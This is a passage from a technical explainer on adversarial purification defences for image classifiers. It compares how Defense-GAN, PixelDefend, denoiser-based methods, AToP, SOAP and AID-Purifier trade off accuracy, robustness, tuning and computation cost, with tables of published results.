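5. Keep the $z$ whose image ended up closest to $x$, and give that image, $G(z^*)$, to the classifier.

Samangouei and colleagues used $L = 200$ and $R = 10$ in most of their experiments. Their published code lets users adjust a third setting, the step size $\eta$.

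### How long to search

Samangouei and colleagues tested the effect of $L$ by varying it from 25 to 1,600 search steps while keeping $R$ at 10. They used a black-box FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3. The attacker trained its substitute classifier on 150 real images and on synthetic ones that the target had labelled. Such an attack cut the accuracy of an undefended MNIST classifier, of nearly the same design as the one in this test, from 96.2% to 21.3%.

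The figures below are for classifiers trained on the generator's reconstructions. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under this one attack.

| Steps L (R = 10) | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 40.4% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 85.2% | 86.8% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 48.1% |
| 200 | 98.6% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 51.2% |
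| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% | 94.9% | 51.3% |
| 800 | 99.3% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% | 96.4% | 53.4% |

Clean accuracy keeps rising with $L$ because a longer search gets closer to the original image. Robust accuracy on MNIST peaks at 400 steps and then falls. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a search with too many steps retains some of the adversarial noise.

The algebra shows why. When the input is $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ for the attacker's change, the search minimises

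$$\|G(z) - (x+\delta)\|^2 = \|G(z) - x\|^2 - 2\,(G(z) - x)\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2 .$$

The last term is a constant. Minimising the first term moves the generated image towards the clean one, as the defender wants. The middle term lowers the total whenever the generated image departs from the clean one in the direction of the attack. Early in the search, $G(z)$ is far from both the clean and the attacked image, and moving it towards one also moves it towards the other. Later, when the digit's main shape is in place, much of the remaining reduction in the total comes from reproducing whatever part of $\delta$ the generator can draw.

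A perfect projection may therefore be worse than an unfinished one. The defender has to stop after the search has recovered the picture but before it recovers the noise, and cannot identify that point from the distance alone.

### How many starting points

A single search often gets stuck. Suppose the input is a 7 and the random start produces a 1. Gradient descent adjusts the slant and thickness of the 1 until no small change to $z$ improves the match, even if a very different $z$ would produce a much closer 7. Taking more steps from there doesn't help, but restarting from another random $z$ may.

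With $L$ fixed at 100, the number of starts had a very large effect on MNIST:

| Starts R (L = 100) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

With one start, the purifier causes the classifier to mislabel almost 30% of images that nobody has attacked. (The row for ten starts uses the same settings as the $L = 100$ row of the previous table, but its clean accuracy is 98.1% instead of 97.3%. Differences of a point or so between settings therefore mean little.)

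A classifier trained on original images, which is the same for every value of $R$, scored 64.4% on clean images with one start. If every start had that same independent chance of success on every image, and one success were enough, accuracy would be 87.3% with two starts and 99.4% with five. The measured figures were 80.8% and 92.1%. Some images are probably hard to reach from almost any start, and sometimes the closest generated image has the wrong label.

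Extra starts are still a better use of computation than extra steps. *Invert and Defend* (2019) proposes measuring the computation in a search as $L \times R$. Twenty starts of 100 steps and ten starts of 200 steps both come to 2,000, but the twenty starts did better on clean images (99.7% against 98.6%) and on attacked ones (94.6% against 92.1%). Ten starts of 50 steps also did better than five of 100 on attacked images (85.2% against 82.0%).

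Robust accuracy was still rising at 20 starts, the most that Samangouei and colleagues tried, but it might not keep rising. Like adding steps, adding starts brings the search closer to the best match for the attacked image, so in principle it can also restore the adversarial noise.

Another option is to replace the random starts with a single good one. *Invert and Defend* trains an encoder, a network that predicts a suitable $z$ from the image, and starts the search there. This saves most of the computation, but the encoder is another network to train, and it has to predict $z$ from the attacked image.

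### Choosing L and R without knowing the attack

The results that Samangouei and colleagues report for different budgets help to explain their warning that these settings may be hard to tune. With $L = 400$ and $R = 10$, accuracy under attack was:

| FGSM budget ε | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| 0.15 | 98.4% | 82.7% |
| 0.20 | 97.7% | 74.9% |
| 0.25 | 96.4% | 63.8% |
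| 0.30 | 93.1% | 51.3% |

On MNIST at a budget of 0.10, the system is almost as accurate as on clean images with the same settings (98.7%). The noise hardly lowers accuracy, so most of the remaining errors probably come from the search, and more steps would probably help. At 0.30, more steps lower accuracy. A defender who tunes $L$ on strong attacks will therefore stop too early on weak ones, while tuning on weak attacks will let the noise from strong ones back into the cleaned image. The paper varied $L$ at only one budget, so it doesn't show how much the best value changes with the budget.

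The right setting also depends on how common attacks are. On MNIST, going from 400 steps to 1,600 raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points on clean images and lowered it by 2.5 on attacked ones. If all errors matter equally, the longer search makes fewer errors overall as long as less than about 27% of the inputs are adversarial. A bank reading cheques might care much more about errors on adversarial inputs, and so prefer the shorter search even if attacks are rare.

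### Harder images

The defence works much less well on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, partly because a strong attack removes details that no purifier can restore. Samangouei and colleagues point out that at a budget of 0.3 even a person has trouble telling what the clothing is. But even at a budget of 0.10, the results are about ten points worse than on MNIST.

The best search length also differs between datasets. For Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy was highest at 800 steps, and the small drop at 1,600 is within the reported variation. With a classifier trained on original images, robust accuracy was still rising at 1,600 steps. Using 400 steps, the best setting for MNIST, would lower accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by about four points.

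Some of these results are also erratic. For the classifier trained on originals, clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 56.0% with one start, 77.9% with two, 67.3% with five and 81.9% with ten. Keeping the best of five starts should give matches at least as close as keeping the best of two, yet accuracy fell by more than ten points. The reported variation for each figure is less than one point, which is too small to explain the fall, and the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

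The hardest images in the paper are colour faces from CelebA, cropped to 64 by 64 pixels, which the classifiers had to label as male or female. Without a defence, the classifiers labelled 94.6% to 96.5% of clean images correctly. Defense-GAN used 200 steps but only two starts, and kept accuracy between 91.4% and 92.6% under FGSM. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was between 74.7% and 82.1%, compared with 91.6% to 98.9% on MNIST. Guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so this is a much weaker result than the same percentage on ten digits. These attacks had white-box access, but later attacks designed around the search lowered Defense-GAN's accuracy far more.

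The paper gives no accuracy for clean faces after purification, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss comes from the generator's imperfect faces and how much from the attack. It also gives no results for other values of $L$ and $R$, so it is unclear whether two starts were enough, although on MNIST two were far too few.

Nie and colleagues later ran a similar search on larger face photographs with StyleGAN2, a much stronger generator. They minimised a perceptual distance, which is meant to reflect how similar two images look more closely than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The recovered faces barely changed after 500 steps, so stopping there saves time. It may not be the safest choice under attack, though, because a search can settle on an image that includes some of the noise.

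### Time per image

Samangouei and colleagues timed the search on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images with one GeForce GTX TITAN X graphics card. The average times in seconds per image included:

| Starts R | L = 50 | L = 100 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.137 | 0.273 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.170 | 0.338 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 0.209 | 0.414 | 0.825 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the time, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The starts don't depend on each other, so a graphics card with spare capacity can run them in parallel, and going from one start to 20 increases the time by only about half. Twenty starts of 100 steps are therefore faster than ten starts of 200 steps (0.414 seconds against 0.675), and they are also more accurate. The saving depends on that spare capacity. When *Defense-VAE* (2018) timed Defense-GAN on 1,000 images, doubling the number of starts doubled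 the time.

At the usual settings of $L = 200$ and $R = 10$, one image takes 0.675 seconds. This gives

$$\frac{1}{0.675} \approx 1.5 \text{ images per second}, \qquad 10{,}000 \times 0.675 = 6{,}750 \text{ seconds},$$

or just under two hours for the MNIST test set. If the time keeps growing in proportion to $L$, a search of 1,600 steps takes about 5.4 seconds per image and 15 hours for the test set.

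Samangouei and colleagues considered these times acceptable for most applications. They are fine for a website that occasionally checks an uploaded photograph. A camera recording 30 frames per second would need about 20 such cards to keep up, even for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Newer cards are faster, but they still have to run the 200 steps of one search in sequence. Other designs have also become faster. *Instant Adversarial Purification* (Lei, 2025) reports about 0.05 seconds for a one-step purifier on images of 256 by 256 pixels.

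The slow search also makes tuning take longer. Testing all seven values of $L$ in the first table on 10,000 clean and 10,000 attacked images would take about 60 hours on the card that Samangouei and colleagues used. Trying several budgets, numbers of starts and step sizes would multiply that time.

### PixelDefend: one value at a time

PixelDefend also searches at test time, but it has no generator that makes whole images. Song and colleagues wanted the most probable image $x^*$ close to the input $x$:

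$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{defend}} .$$

The probability $p$ comes from the PixelCNN, and $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ limits how far the purifier may change each value. Finding the exact maximum would take far too much computation. Gradient-based optimisation also worked poorly. On ten attacked CIFAR-10 images, with 100 random starts each, most runs of a standard method failed to make the image more probable, and many made it less probable.

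PixelDefend uses a greedy procedure, which makes the best choice for one value and never returns to it. It goes through the image row by row, starting at the top left. At each position, the PixelCNN gives a probability for each of the 256 possible values, based on the part of the image already cleaned. PixelDefend then replaces the value there with the most probable one within the permitted range. For example, if a value is 120 and $\varepsilon_{\text{defend}}$ is 16, it chooses from 104 to 136.

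Defense-GAN has no such limit, so its output can be any image that the generator can make, however far from the input. PixelDefend's limit is hard to set. If it is too small, PixelDefend can't undo the attack, and if it is very large, every input turns into roughly the same highly probable image. Song and colleagues chose values larger than most of the attacks they expected, 16 for CIFAR-10 and 32 for Fashion-MNIST, so this setting also depends on a guess about the attacker.

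The guess lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 85% for one CIFAR-10 classifier and from 89% to 82% for another. Song and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive version that leaves an image alone if the PixelCNN already assigns it a high enough probability. With a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on FGSM examples, this raised clean accuracy from 88% to 90% without making the system less robust. But they set the probability threshold using the attacks in their tests, and acknowledged that this version is no longer independent of the attack.

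PixelDefend's best-known CIFAR-10 result, a rise in accuracy from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack, compares two adversarially trained classifiers, only the second of which had the adaptive purifier in front of it. For an ordinarily trained network of the same kind, plain PixelDefend raised accuracy from 0% to 46% at the same budget of 8, and to only 24% at a budget of 16.

PixelDefend needs 3,072 consecutive predictions to clean a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 200 consecutive steps for Defense-GAN. PixelDefend is still faster in measured time, at 3.6 images per second, or about 46 minutes for 10,000 images, though the comparison is rough because the graphics cards and images differ. Each of its steps is quick because the program stores and reuses earlier calculations, whereas each Defense-GAN step goes forward and back through the whole generator.

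However, the number of predictions grows with the number of pixels. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so cleaning it would take about 18 seconds if each prediction took the same time.

### Rejecting suspicious images

The distance that remains at the end of Defense-GAN's search can also serve as an alarm. A generator trained on clean images should match a clean input more closely than an attacked one. Samangouei and colleagues therefore proposed treating an image as attacked if

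$$\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2 > \theta ,$$

where the defender chooses the threshold $\theta$. The test costs nothing extra, since the search has already computed the distance. MagNet's detectors work on the same principle with an autoencoder's copy in place of $G(z^*)$.

In tests on FGSM, detection worked best with many steps and especially with many starts. A search that gets stuck leaves a large distance even for a clean image, which then looks like an attacked one. Choosing $L$ therefore involves another trade-off. Longer searches improve detection and accuracy on clean images, but on MNIST the longest ones reduced accuracy on attacked digits after cleaning.

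Attacks with small budgets were difficult to detect without many false alarms. An attack that changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by $\varepsilon$ has a squared size of $784\,\varepsilon^2$, which is about 71 at a budget of 0.3 but only 8 at 0.1. Suppose clean images usually have squared distances of up to 20, so the defender sets $\theta = 20$. Take an image with a squared distance of 6 before the attack, and assume that the generator reproduces none of the noise and that the attack's squared size adds to this distance. At 0.3 the squared distance rises to about 77 and the test rejects the image. At 0.1 it rises to 14, which is normal for a clean image. Lowering $\theta$ to 13 would catch the attack but also reject every clean image with a squared distance between 13 and 20.

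A detector and a purifier can partly make up for each other's weaknesses, because small changes are easier to repair and large ones are easier to detect. Meng and Chen tested this on CIFAR-10 with Carlini-Wagner attacks of increasing strength. The autoencoder handled the weak attacks and the detectors caught the strong ones. Accuracy dipped at intermediate strengths, where the images were too damaged to repair reliably but not unusual enough to reject. It stayed above 80% throughout, but these attacks weren't designed to exploit the dip.

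Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. At their permitted false-alarm rates, MagNet's three CIFAR-10 detectors might together reject up to 2.5% of clean images. If 10 out of 10,000 images are adversarial and the detectors catch them all, they could also reject about 250 clean images. Someone then has to review the rejected images, or the service has to refuse them.

Real inputs may also be unusual for harmless reasons. Song and colleagues give figures for a test that rejects images with too low a probability under their PixelCNN. At one threshold, it would reject 175 of 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With random noise of up to 8 added to each colour value, it would reject 9,874 of them, although the classifier could still label 87.3% of the noisy images correctly without a purifier.

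## Fitting the purifier to the classifier

In two-stage training, the classifier trains on real images but then receives reconstructions, and the purifier never learns which details determine the label. Several designs reduce these mismatches by linking the two networks more closely, but each is less convenient than an add-on purifier.

### How much accuracy the mismatch costs

Samangouei and colleagues measured the effect for Defense-GAN. They trained one classifier on original Fashion-MNIST images and another of the same design on the generator's reconstructions of those images, then tested both on reconstructions of clean test images. With 200 search steps and ten starts, the classifier trained on reconstructions labelled 91.5% of the images correctly and the one trained on originals 83.7%, a gap that would disappear if the generator were perfect.

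A longer search brings each reconstruction closer to its original, but it didn't close the gap between the two classifiers. The difference was 4.4 percentage points at 25 steps, grew to 9.3 at 400 and was still 5.2 at 1,600. With 100 steps and a single start, which often produces a poor match, the difference was 28 points (84.3% against 56.0%). Many of those poor matches evidently contained enough information to identify the clothing, but only a classifier trained on similar images could use it. On MNIST, the difference at 200 steps and ten starts was only 1.5 points.

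Oddly, the classifier trained on reconstructions reached 96.4% with the longest search, while the best undefended Fashion-MNIST classifier in the paper reached 93.5%. A reconstruction can't contain more information about the label than the original image. Perhaps the generator removes variation that confuses a small classifier, but the paper doesn't discuss this, so the gap may be a different size in other systems.

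The purifier's side of the mismatch is easiest to see in images where a tiny area decides the label. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (Ankile, Midgley and Weisshaar, 2023) tests purification on scans of lymph node tissue, which count as cancerous if even one pixel in the central region shows a tumour. The purifier, a diffusion model trained without the classifier, visibly destroyed some details of the tissue. Clean accuracy stayed close to the classifier's original 87%, so the lost details rarely changed the label. But the purifier's training gave it no information about which details were safe to lose, and average accuracy over 1,000 scans can stay high even if the classifier misses a few tumours after purification.

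### Retraining the classifier on purified images

The simplest fix is to leave the purifier unchanged and train the classifier on its output, as Samangouei and colleagues did. Each network keeps its own loss, and the purifier can still be trained without labels or adversarial examples.

For Defense-GAN, however, the defender has to run the search on every training image. At 0.675 seconds each, the 50,000 Fashion-MNIST training images take

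$$50{,}000 \times 0.675 = 33{,}750 \text{ seconds},$$

or more than nine hours on the graphics card that Samangouei and colleagues used. The defender can store the results and train several classifiers on them, but a new generator or a different search length changes the reconstructions. The owner also has to replace the classifier already in service, which an add-on was supposed to avoid.

It is less clear that retraining helps against attacks. In the Fashion-MNIST example with 200 steps and ten starts, retraining raised accuracy under a black-box FGSM attack from 45.9% to 51.2%. But Samangouei and colleagues tested four other classifiers, each against attacks from two substitute networks. In five of these eight tests, the classifier trained on original images did better, and its average accuracy was higher (51.8% against 49.1%). Reconstructions of attacked images contain errors that reconstructions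 of clean images don't, so a classifier trained only on reconstructions of clean images may classify them less accurately.

A classifier can also train on attacked images that have passed through the purifier. Li, Yin and colleagues, in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, first train a small autoencoder $M$ on clean images and then fix it. The classifier $f_\theta$ trains behind it on

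$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(M(x+\delta)), y\big)\Big],$$

which is ordinary adversarial training with an autoencoder in the way. This gives up independence from the attack as well as the unmodified classifier. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the autoencoder must stay hidden, because an attacker who discovers it can target the pair and weaken its effect significantly. They suggest keeping spare autoencoders, trained on the same clean images, and replacing the exposed one without retraining the classifier. That may delay an attacker, but it doesn't help against a white-box attacker who knows about the replacement too.

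### Training the purifier on the classifier's features

The defender can instead keep the classifier fixed and use it to train the purifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, began with two denoisers for ImageNet that were meant to restore each attacked image pixel by pixel. One was an autoencoder with a narrow middle, and the other was a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder to the decoder.

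The U-net restored the pixels of attacked images much better than the plain autoencoder, with an average error of 0.014 against 0.036 at an attack budget of 4/255. But it raised the classifier's accuracy on those images only from 14.5% to 20.0%, while the autoencoder raised it to 51.4%. The autoencoder did this even though its output was about twice as far from the clean image as the attacked image had been (0.018). It presumably blurred away much of the attack along with the detail, which would also explain why it lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%.

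Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's activations for clean and denoised images, layer by layer, to find out why a small pixel error could do so much damage. With the U-net denoiser, the difference was small at the input but grew at each layer, and by the top it was almost as large as for an attacked image without denoising. They call this error amplification. A pixel loss can't prevent it, because it penalizes two errors of the same size equally even if the classifier amplifies only one.

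They therefore kept the U-net and replaced its loss with

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $\hat{x}$ is the denoised version of the attacked image, and $f_l$ gives the classifier's activations at layer $l$. The version they preferred uses the logits, the raw class scores just before the classifier converts them to probabilities. Another version uses the ordinary classification loss, which requires true labels.

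| Denoiser | Clean | Attacked, ε = 4/255 | Attacked, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| U-net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| U-net, classification loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

With the same network and training images, the logit loss lowers clean accuracy by half a point and raises accuracy under the weaker attack from 20.0% to 75.2%. The denoised images have more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The denoiser removes part of the attack and also adds changes that push the classifier back towards the right answer.

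These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues call them white-box attacks but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the correct term. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists this denoiser among several input-cleaning defences that more sophisticated attacks soon broke. The table is therefore good evidence that the loss function matters, but it doesn't show that the system can resist an attacker who knows about the denoiser.

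The denoiser needs the classifier's gradients and a supply of attacked images, so it depends on both the classifier and the attacks. However, the classifier stays unchanged, and the logit loss needs no labels. Liao and colleagues trained the denoiser on 30,000 clean photographs, each attacked in seven ways, while the adversarially trained classifier they compared it with had used all 1.2 million.

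Liao and colleagues also found that a denoiser trained with an Inception classifier protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained for the ResNet. Under the stronger attack, the ResNet scored 71.7% with the Inception-trained denoiser and 72.9% with its own. On clean images, it scored a point lower with the Inception-trained denoiser. In a separate experiment, they left 250 of the 1,000 classes out of the denoiser's training. On those classes, the denoiser raised accuracy under the stronger attack from 15.3% to 65.7%. They nevertheless trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers in their winning entry to a 2017 defence competition.

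### Fine-tuning the purifier on classification loss

A purifier can also learn directly from the label that the classifier gives to its output. Salman and colleagues tested how much access to the classifier this requires. Their denoiser $D$ removes ordinary Gaussian noise $\eta$, and its training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(F(D(x+\eta)),\, f(x)\big)\Big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $F$ gives the frozen classifier's probabilities, and $f(x)$ is the label the same classifier gives the clean image. The denoiser therefore learns to preserve the classifier's own decision, right or wrong, and needs no true labels.

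The complete system adds random noise to many copies of an image, denoises and classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. This makes it possible to prove, with high probability, that no change within a certain $\ell_2$ distance alters the result. Certified accuracy is the share of images that are classified correctly and have this guarantee. On CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.5, it was 3% without a denoiser, 20% with a denoiser trained without access to the classifier, and 41% with one trained through the classifier's gradients. Training the classifier itself on noisy images gave 45%, so in this case the denoiser trained through gradients provided most of the improvement that retraining the classifier would have.

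On ImageNet, access to the classifier added much less (33% with access, 31% without). To train denoisers without access, Salman and colleagues used surrogates, which are other classifiers for the same task. The ImageNet surrogates were ResNets, like the target. This suggests that a purifier can be fitted to a classifier nobody can inspect if a similar one is available. They also used surrogates to apply the method to four commercial image-recognition services. Retraining the ImageNet classifier still did far better, at 52%.

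*Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the classification loss to make a GAN purifier resist adversarial examples directly. It starts with DeepFill, a GAN that fills in missing parts of images. A random transform $t$ damages each image before it reaches the GAN. In the version that worked best, $t$ adds Gaussian noise and then blanks out small patches that together cover about a quarter of the image. The damage disrupts the attacker's pattern, and the GAN rebuilds the image from what remains.

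Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Load a pretrained classifier $f$ and a pretrained purifier $g$.
2. Take a batch of labelled images and attack them to get $x' = x + \delta$.
3. Pass $x'$ through the transform, the purifier and the classifier, and compute the loss.
4. Keep the classifier's parameters fixed and update the purifier's by gradient descent.
5. Repeat for the chosen number of epochs and keep the new purifier.

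The loss adds a classification term to the GAN's original loss:

$$L_g = \mathbb{E}[D(x')] - \mathbb{E}[D(g(t(x')))] + \mathbb{E}\big[\|x' - g(t(x'))\|_1\big] + \lambda \max_{\delta} \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\, f(g(t(x')))\big),$$

where $D$ is now the discriminator and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first two terms come from the GAN's contest between generator and discriminator, and the third keeps the output close to the input. The last term penalises the purifier when the classifier mislabels its output under the most harmful permitted change. In practice Lin and colleagues approximate that change with FGSM, a single step.

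Oddly, the third term compares the output with the attacked image $x'$ instead of the clean one, so on its own it rewards the purifier for reproducing the attack. Only the random damage and the classification term counteract this. Lin and colleagues accept that some of the perturbation may survive as long as the classifier gets the label right.

The fine-tuning raised the GAN purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.57% to 72.85%, measured with AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. It raised an autoencoder-based purifier's from 44.73% to 59.18%. The tests used 512 images, so the GAN's gain is 68 images, which is too many to be chance. Its lead over DiffPure (70.64%) is only about 11 images, which could be chance.

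Fine-tuning also reduced the mismatch on clean images. In a test with a smaller classifier, a ResNet-18, fine-tuning the purifier raised clean accuracy from 84.2% to 90.0%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone gave the best clean accuracy, while fine-tuning on attacked images gave the best robustness.

The purifier was trained on FGSM examples, and when the transform only blanked out patches, the purifier learned mostly to recognise FGSM noise. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 16.6% to 92.0%, but under a 20-step PGD attack it reached only 36.7%. When the transform also added Gaussian noise, accuracy was 89.8% under FGSM and 84.6% under PGD, so the random damage is a large part of why the defence works against other attacks. The system also reached 56.4% against an attack that bends images slightly instead of changing colour values, compared with 4.8% for a classifier adversarially trained on $\ell_\infty$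 attacks.

Some of these figures fall under stronger attacks. The ResNet-18 tests approximated the purifier's gradient as 1, as if it passed its input through unchanged, which may miss better attacks. Lin and colleagues also ran PGD with gradients averaged over repeated runs, to reduce the effect of the random transform. With a budget of 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, accuracy after 20 steps was 68.8% with fine-tuning and 63.1% without. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget was 73.4%, although with a different classifier. The 5.7-point gain from fine-tuning is less than half the gain under AutoAttack in the $\ell_\infty$ test. An attack designed for this purifier might lower the 72.85%, so that figure is best treated as an upper limit.

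AToP is one of the few recent methods for which a GAN has a clear practical advantage over a diffusion model. Its training loss requires purifying every attacked image, which is slow with a diffusion model. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with the GAN and 144 minutes with a diffusion model, about 140 times as long.

The classifier doesn't change, so its owner can still use it without the purifier. But the purifier now depends on that classifier's gradients, true labels and a choice of training attack. Lin and colleagues don't report how well a purifier fine-tuned for one classifier protects another, so a defender with several classifiers should plan to fine-tune once for each.

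### Sharing an auxiliary task

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, do without a separate purifier network. In their system, SOAP, an encoder $e$ turns the image into features, and two smaller parts use the same features. One part, $c$, predicts the class. The other, $h$, does an auxiliary task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far someone has rotated the image. All three train together on

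$$\min \; L_{cls}\big(c(e(x)), y\big) + \alpha\, L_{aux}\big(h(e(x))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of the auxiliary task.

The idea is that an attack which disturbs the features enough to change the class will also harm the auxiliary task. When an image arrives, the system can't measure its classification loss because it doesn't know the label, but it can measure the auxiliary loss. It therefore runs something like a PGD attack in reverse, changing the image in small steps to lower the auxiliary loss:

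$$\min_{\delta} \; L_{aux}\big(h(e(x+\delta))\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{pfy}} .$$

Five steps were enough in their experiments, compared with the usual 200 in Defense-GAN. The system also chooses the limit $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ for each image by trying several values and keeping the smallest one that minimises the auxiliary loss. This partly solves the problem of tuning a purifier without knowing the attacker's budget.

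The auxiliary task has to suit the data. Rotation doesn't work for MNIST, because a 0 or an 8 looks much the same upside down and a 6 turns into a 9. Shi and colleagues had the network reconstruct the digits instead. For CIFAR-10, where reconstruction is difficult, their best task was label consistency, in which the classifier should give similar scores to two differently cropped and flipped versions of an image.

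With label consistency and a ResNet-18, SOAP's accuracy under PGD was 51.4%, compared with 42.1% for adversarial training, although SOAP's accuracy was much lower in a later re-evaluation with stronger attacks. Clean accuracy fell from 90.5% to 84.1%. About two-thirds of that loss came from the joint training, which includes noisy images and had already lowered accuracy to 86.4% before purification. With rotation as the task, joint training alone lowered clean accuracy to 73.6%. With label consistency and a larger classifier, clean accuracy fell much less, from 95.1% to 91.9%.

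SOAP needs neither a GAN nor attacked images for training, and it purifies the same features the classifier uses. But it can't be added to a finished classifier, because the encoder has to learn both classification and the auxiliary task. The owner must train a new classifier and accept any effect the auxiliary task has on its clean accuracy.

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, use one network for both classification and denoising. It models the joint distribution of images and labels. A forward pass gives the class, and the network's gradient gives a denoised image. They found it more robust than a standard classifier, but it has no separate purifier to detach, replace or reuse.

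### Training both networks adversarially

Two separate networks are most closely fitted to each other when both are trained against attacks, as in the joint objective that Yoon and colleagues wrote down. In each round, the defender attacks the current classifier, updates the purifier so that the classifier labels the repaired images correctly, and then updates the classifier on both repaired and unrepaired images. This adapts the classifier to the purifier's output and makes it more robust to attacks that get past the purifier.

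Training both networks addresses both sides of the mismatch but gives up almost every advantage of an add-on. The defender needs labels, attacks and permission to change the classifier, and each network will probably work less well if the other is replaced. Ankile and colleagues considered training their diffusion model together with the tissue classifier, but noted that the defence would no longer be model-agnostic. Training also takes longer, which is why Lin and colleagues criticise earlier work that fine-tuned both networks. In AToP, they freeze the classifier.

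A practical compromise is to train the classifier adversarially and then add a purifier. Lin and colleagues found that combining AToP with such a classifier raised robust accuracy further but lowered clean accuracy.

### Adding a purifier to a robust classifier

Whether an unfitted GAN helps a classifier that is already robust depends heavily on the data. *AID-Purifier* (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021) tests several purifiers in front of three adversarially trained classifiers. Its own purifier is a small discriminator that takes the activations of two layers of the frozen classifier as input and estimates how likely the image is to be adversarial. It cleans an image by changing the pixels step by step, within a fixed limit, to lower that estimate. It is trained on PGD examples and on mixtures of these with clean images, so that it can also handle partly cleaned images.

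For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the table gives accuracy under whichever of four attacks lowered it most. Each column heading is the name of the method's first author.

| Purifier | Mądry classifier | Zhang classifier | Lee classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.63% | 36.72% | 46.17% |
| Defense-GAN | 28.42% | 38.60% | 43.42% |
| PixelDefend | 52.83% | 55.42% | 64.14% |
| AID-Purifier | 49.85% | 44.76% | 62.70% |

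Defense-GAN helped the two weaker classifiers and harmed the strongest one, while the other two purifiers helped all three. The large gains in the first column call for some caution because that classifier was unusually poor to begin with. It labelled only 67.4% of clean images correctly, and AID-Purifier raised even that figure to 89.2%.

On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN lowered the accuracy of three classifiers from 51.64% to 18.29%, from 55.32% to 17.99% and from 46.44% to 17.63%. The classifiers started almost nine points apart but ended up within one point of each other, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost most of the information the classifiers needed. If so, a better classifier or retraining on reconstructions could recover little accuracy, and the defender would need a better generator. Shi and colleagues had left Defense-GAN out of their CIFAR-10 comparison because, they said,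 it doesn't work on that dataset. AID-Purifier improved all three classifiers, but only by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

AID-Purifier cannot replace a robust classifier. With an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, its accuracy under attack was only 1.35%, compared with 11.68% for Defense-GAN and 29.41% for PixelDefend. These attacks targeted only the classifier. In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues attacked both the classifier and the purifier and found that purification still helped.

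They also measured the cost on CIFAR-10:

| Purifier | Training time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 197 minutes | 0.13 seconds |
| PixelDefend | 1,056 minutes | 40.54 seconds |
| AID-Purifier | 15 minutes | 0.59 seconds |

The discriminator trains about 13 times faster than Defense-GAN, but Defense-GAN cleans each image more than four times faster. If the training times stay the same, the total cost is equal after

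$$\frac{(197 - 15) \times 60}{0.59 - 0.13} \approx 24{,}000 \text{ images},$$

and a busy service could reach that number within a day. The comparison also depends on how many classifiers there are. A discriminator reads the layers of one particular classifier, so each classifier needs its own, while one GAN can serve them all. From 14 classifiers onwards, the GAN would take less training time. On CIFAR-10, of course, neither saving is worth much if the GAN cuts robust accuracy by more than half.

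### What to retrain when something changes

The more closely a purifier fits its classifier, the more work a later change causes, such as a move to a larger network for the same task. New classes are especially difficult for Defense-GAN, because its generator may be unable to produce images of them. A new input source, such as a different camera or scanner, can make every clean image unlike those the purifier was trained on.

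The table shows what the defender would probably have to retrain. Most entries follow from how each system is trained, but the third row's entries for a new classifier and new classes draw on experiments by Liao and colleagues. After any of these changes, the defender has to measure clean and robust accuracy again, even if nothing needs retraining.

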